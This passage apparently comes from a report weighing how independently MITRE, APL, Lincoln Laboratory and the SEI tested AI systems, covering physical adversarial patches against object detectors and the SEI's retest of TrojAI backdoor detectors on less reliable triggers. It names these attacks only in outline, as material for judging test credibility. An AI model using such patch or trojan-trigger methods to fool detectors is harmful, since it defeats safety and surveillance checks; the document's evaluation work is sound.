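MITRE's test with photographs of printed patches does well on most of these questions. MITRE staff chose the attacks, but the three detectors were public models built by others, and volunteers took the pictures. MITRE released the photographs, so anyone can repeat the scoring. The team also reported results that made its own work look less impressive, such as the success of the detector trained on random noise.

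APL funded its 2020 patch study itself, so no program office was waiting for a particular answer. The researchers chose the attacks themselves and reported labels that failed as well as ones that worked. The study's weakness is its test conditions, because the team did not print the patches.

Lincoln was demonstrating its own software, the Responsible AI Toolbox, so it had an interest in showing that it worked. It reduced that problem by releasing the code, which lets another tester repeat the attack with different tools. The Defense Department cleared the paper for unlimited distribution, but the paper doesn't give exact accuracies, so a reader has to rerun the experiment to check them.

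The SEI's best example of independence is its retest of the top TrojAI entries on less reliable triggers. IARPA paid for the program, and contractors had built the detectors. The retest weakened a perfect score that the program could have advertised, yet IARPA's program manager put his name to the report on it. The SEI had also helped to design the program's test models, so it was criticizing work that was partly its own.

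All four tests used public or purpose-built models, and no manufacturer stood to lose a contract over any of them. The tests are reasonable evidence that the centers' researchers report unwelcome results when little is at stake, but weaker evidence that they would do so if, for example, the Army had already bought a thousand drones and a center found that a tarpaulin hides a truck from them. In that situation the office has to rely on the terms it set in advance: a fixed scoring period, a second recipient for the results, a copy of the raw data held by another center, and the testers' right to attach a dissent that nobody in the program may edit.
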